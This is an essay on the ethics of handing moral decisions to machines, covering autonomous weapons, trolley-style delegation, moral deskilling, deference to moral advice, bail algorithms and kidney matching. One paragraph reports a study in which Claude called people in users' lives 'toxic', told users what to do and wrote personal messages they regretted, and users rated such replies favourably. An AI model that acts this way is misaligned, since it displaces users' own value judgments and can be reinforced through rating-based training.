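To support this, they imagine a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by other people's suffering but always obeys the laws of war. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a government that recruited an army of such men. They argue that an autonomous weapon resembles this soldier.

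*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal. Some kill out of hatred or revenge, whereas a machine cannot act for a bad reason. If motives matter, a weapon without motives may be preferable to an ordinary soldier whose motives will probably, but not certainly, be good. This is a strong reply to anyone who compares machines with soldiers at their best.

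Accuracy can matter more than motives. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgment selects the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, using the soldier would mean attacking 15 more wrong targets, and the soldier's better motives would not help the people killed.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection, even in the case of land mines. Unlike an ordinary mine, one that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill, and they object that it would do so without acting for the right reasons. But they accept that it might still be a moral improvement. They do not provide a way to calculate how many fewer mistakes it would take to outweigh the objection.

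Even if an autonomous weapon fights only as well as a soldier, there is still a reason to use it, because it spares the soldier the risk. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes an earlier argument by Strawser that in a just war it is right to use weapons that keep soldiers out of unnecessary danger.

### Whether delegation changes what is permissible

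Delegating a harmful act to a machine might also make it permissible when it would ordinarily be forbidden, a possibility Eggert (2023) raises in *Autonomised harming*.

Many people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, but may not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. A common explanation is that the person who pushes uses the victim as a means. If part of the wrong lies in the pusher's attitude toward the victim, and a robot has no such attitude, then a robot that pushes the victim may do nothing wrong. People could then get around the prohibition by placing a robot on the footbridge.

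Eggert does not claim to settle this puzzle, but she suggests that one way forward is to look at the victim instead of the agent. The person on the footbridge has a right not to be pushed, whoever or whatever does the pushing. In many cases, the engineer's intention provides a simpler answer. An engineer who programs a robot to push people off footbridges intends to use somebody as a means, even without knowing whom. But when the robot has learned to push and nobody intended it, only the victim's right can explain what is wrong.

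Delegation can also make an act harder to justify. A driver need not steer over a cliff to save five strangers, because morality lets people give some priority to their own lives. But a government has to value its citizens equally, so it is less clear that it may approve cars that give their owners the same priority. Similarly, we may excuse a conscript who shoots a harmless person out of terror, but that excuse doesn't apply to a machine, which feels no terror.

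### Losing the practice of judgment

People learn to judge moral questions partly by facing them. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) argues that practical wisdom and good character require moral skills, and that technology can erode these skills. Vallor compares this with how automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans in the twentieth century. People who stop making a kind of decision may become worse at it, even if the machine gets every case right. Vallor thinks technology could also strengthen moral skills, but that current market and cultural forces do not favor this.

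Followers of Aristotle have a further reason for concern. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, distinguish making things from acting. The point of making a shoe is the shoe, so nothing is lost if a machine makes an equally good one. But acting justly is also part of becoming a just person and living a good life, and people miss that part when a machine decides for them, even if the result is fair.

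The obvious reply is that mistakes made while practising moral judgment harm other people. A defendant's interest in a correct bail decision matters more than the judge's moral development, just as a patient's life matters more than a trainee surgeon's education. Hospitals nevertheless let trainees operate under supervision, because future patients will need surgeons. The argument from skill is strongest when it rests on this practical need. People who write a machine's rules need judgment too, and they can acquire some of it from individual cases. Susienka adds that applying a law to particular people keeps open the question of whether the law is good. The Australian tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt's averaging were reviewing individual debts.

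This loss of skill is hard to assess one decision at a time. No judge loses noticeable skill by delegating a single case, just as no wounded man in the desert in Parfit's example notices an extra thousandth of a pint of water. An institution therefore has to consider how much its staff will still decide after all its delegations.

Some evidence suggests that people hand moral questions to chatbots. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. The study looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote entire personal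 messages for users. Some who sent such messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, partly because the people submitting ratings may have changed. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relies on such ratings could easily miss the problem or make it worse through training.

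The study measures the *potential* for harm in single conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgment deteriorated over time. Sharma and colleagues also note that losing a skill does not necessarily leave people with less control over their lives. Someone with satellite navigation can manage without knowing the stars, but no device can replace a person's ability to tell what matters to them.

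### Taking moral answers on trust

If a chemist says that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, people can sensibly believe it without learning chemistry. Moral answers seem different. In a 2009 example by the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking about it, she asks a reliable friend and accepts the friend's answer that it is. Even if the friend is right, something seems to be missing.

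Part of the explanation may be that moral experts are hard to identify, since there is no agreed test of expertise. That worry disappears if we assume the machine is known to decide well, but Hills's own explanation still applies. Eleanor lacks moral *understanding*, because she doesn't grasp why eating meat is wrong. She therefore cannot justify the answer to others or work out what it implies for eggs or leather, and when she refuses meat, it is not for the reason that makes eating it wrong.

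The source of an answer may matter too. Susienka quotes Robert Sparrow's remark that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not". In Sparrow's view, a moral claim gets some of its force from the life of the person who makes it. Advice to forgive a violent father means more from someone who has had to decide whether to forgive their own, and a chatbot has no such experience.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 by pointing to the people a mistake would hurt. If you know that someone else is less likely to wrong a third person, but you insist on using your own judgment, you put the third person at greater risk for the sake of your independence. This reply is powerful when the decision mainly affects strangers, as in granting bail or allocating organs, but much weaker when it mainly shapes your own life. The objection to deference therefore counts more against asking a chatbot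 whether to forgive your father than against most of the delegation that speed, magnitude and computational complexity are supposed to justify.

The argument for keeping some decisions human has some force inside institutions. An official who accepts a machine's verdict without understanding it has no reasons to give the person affected, who then has nothing to dispute. A written explanation helps only if it gives the considerations that actually determined the result.

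### When people will die unless the machine acts

A warship's automatic guns do not seem to violate Asaro's principle when they destroy a missile, because nobody is aboard it. A harder case is a speedboat carrying two suicide attackers toward a ship with a crew of 200. Suppose the boat appears so close that only the ship's software can fire in time. An absolute bar on machines deciding to kill people would forbid the guns to fire, even though the crew may die as a result. It is very hard to believe that respect for human dignity requires this.

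A defender of the bar might say that the captain made the decision by switching on the guns. That would be a reasonable way to relax the principle, but Asaro requires a specific decision about each use of force. The other objections are weak here because a sailor with half a second to fire would act on reflex, with no time to bear the moral weight, consider reasons or practice judgment.

There is a better argument for an absolute *rule*, even if the moral reason behind it is not absolute. Asaro wants a clear line partly to prevent a slide toward greater autonomy. If a treaty allowed machines to target people whenever lives depended on it, armies could claim this in every case. International law prohibits torture without exception, and people can support that prohibition even if they can imagine a case where torture would be justified. But the argument for such a rule depends on a prediction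 that governments would abuse exceptions so much that allowing them would do more harm than good.

### A judge with too many cases

Dignity counts for much more in an overloaded court, because a judge could hear any one of the cases. It may seem that a large enough number of cases must eventually outweigh it. Let *b* be the average benefit of delegating one case, and *d* the weight of what the defendant loses by not getting a human decision. Delegating *n* cases is better overall only if

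*nb* > *nd*,

and *n* cancels out. Twice as many cases means twice as many people denied a human decision. Volume strengthens the argument for delegation only by raising *b*, as when a crowded court makes defendants wait longer in jail or gives them shorter hearings.

Suppose 200 people a day come before a judge who works eight hours. Each gets 2.4 minutes, which is too little for the attention Susienka has in mind. But she is most concerned about decisions that take away someone's liberty, so the court could let software release the people it rates as low-risk and require the judge to hear everyone else. If the software released 160, the judge would have 12 minutes for each of the other 40. Victims might reasonably want a person to decide on release as well, and a judge who sees only the people the software did not release may come to assume that they are all dangerous. Even so, this arrangement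 could give more recognition to the people facing jail than requiring the judge to decide every case.

Keeping the judge may also make decisions less accurate, since most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Judges with 12 minutes and an open mind might do better. If they did not, the city would have to decide whether a human hearing was worth the extra missed court dates and rearrests. It might well be, since the defendant could lose a job or a home while in jail. An absolute bar would require the human hearing regardless of how it affected anyone.

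### An organ match that no person could compute

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) distinguishes original decisions from derivative ones. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones by applying them. Alrawashdeh would let computers make only derivative decisions, and only if a person is willing to take responsibility for the results. In a kidney exchange, a committee would decide how much age or waiting time should count, and the software would find the matching that best fits those priorities.

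Most of the objections do not apply to the search under this division. Nobody loses a skill, because nobody could ever compare all the combinations. Trusting the software about how many transplants are possible is like trusting the chemist. A patient who misses out may still want someone to take responsibility for the result. The committee can do that by defending its priorities, and a doctor can explain them to the patient and ask for a review if they seem wrong.

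Asaro suggests that arguments like his might also apply to automated denials of health care. If an absolute ban on delegation covered the search for kidney transplants, a coordinator working by hand would find fewer of them, and some patients would go without a kidney so that a human could make the decision. A ban that covered only the choice of priorities would do much less harm, since the committee can make that choice before the software runs.

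Alrawashdeh acknowledges that the line between original and derivative decisions can blur. If a committee has only ranked its patients, its ranking may not settle which of two plans is better, and software that picks one makes an original decision. That decision stays human only if the software shows the committee both plans.
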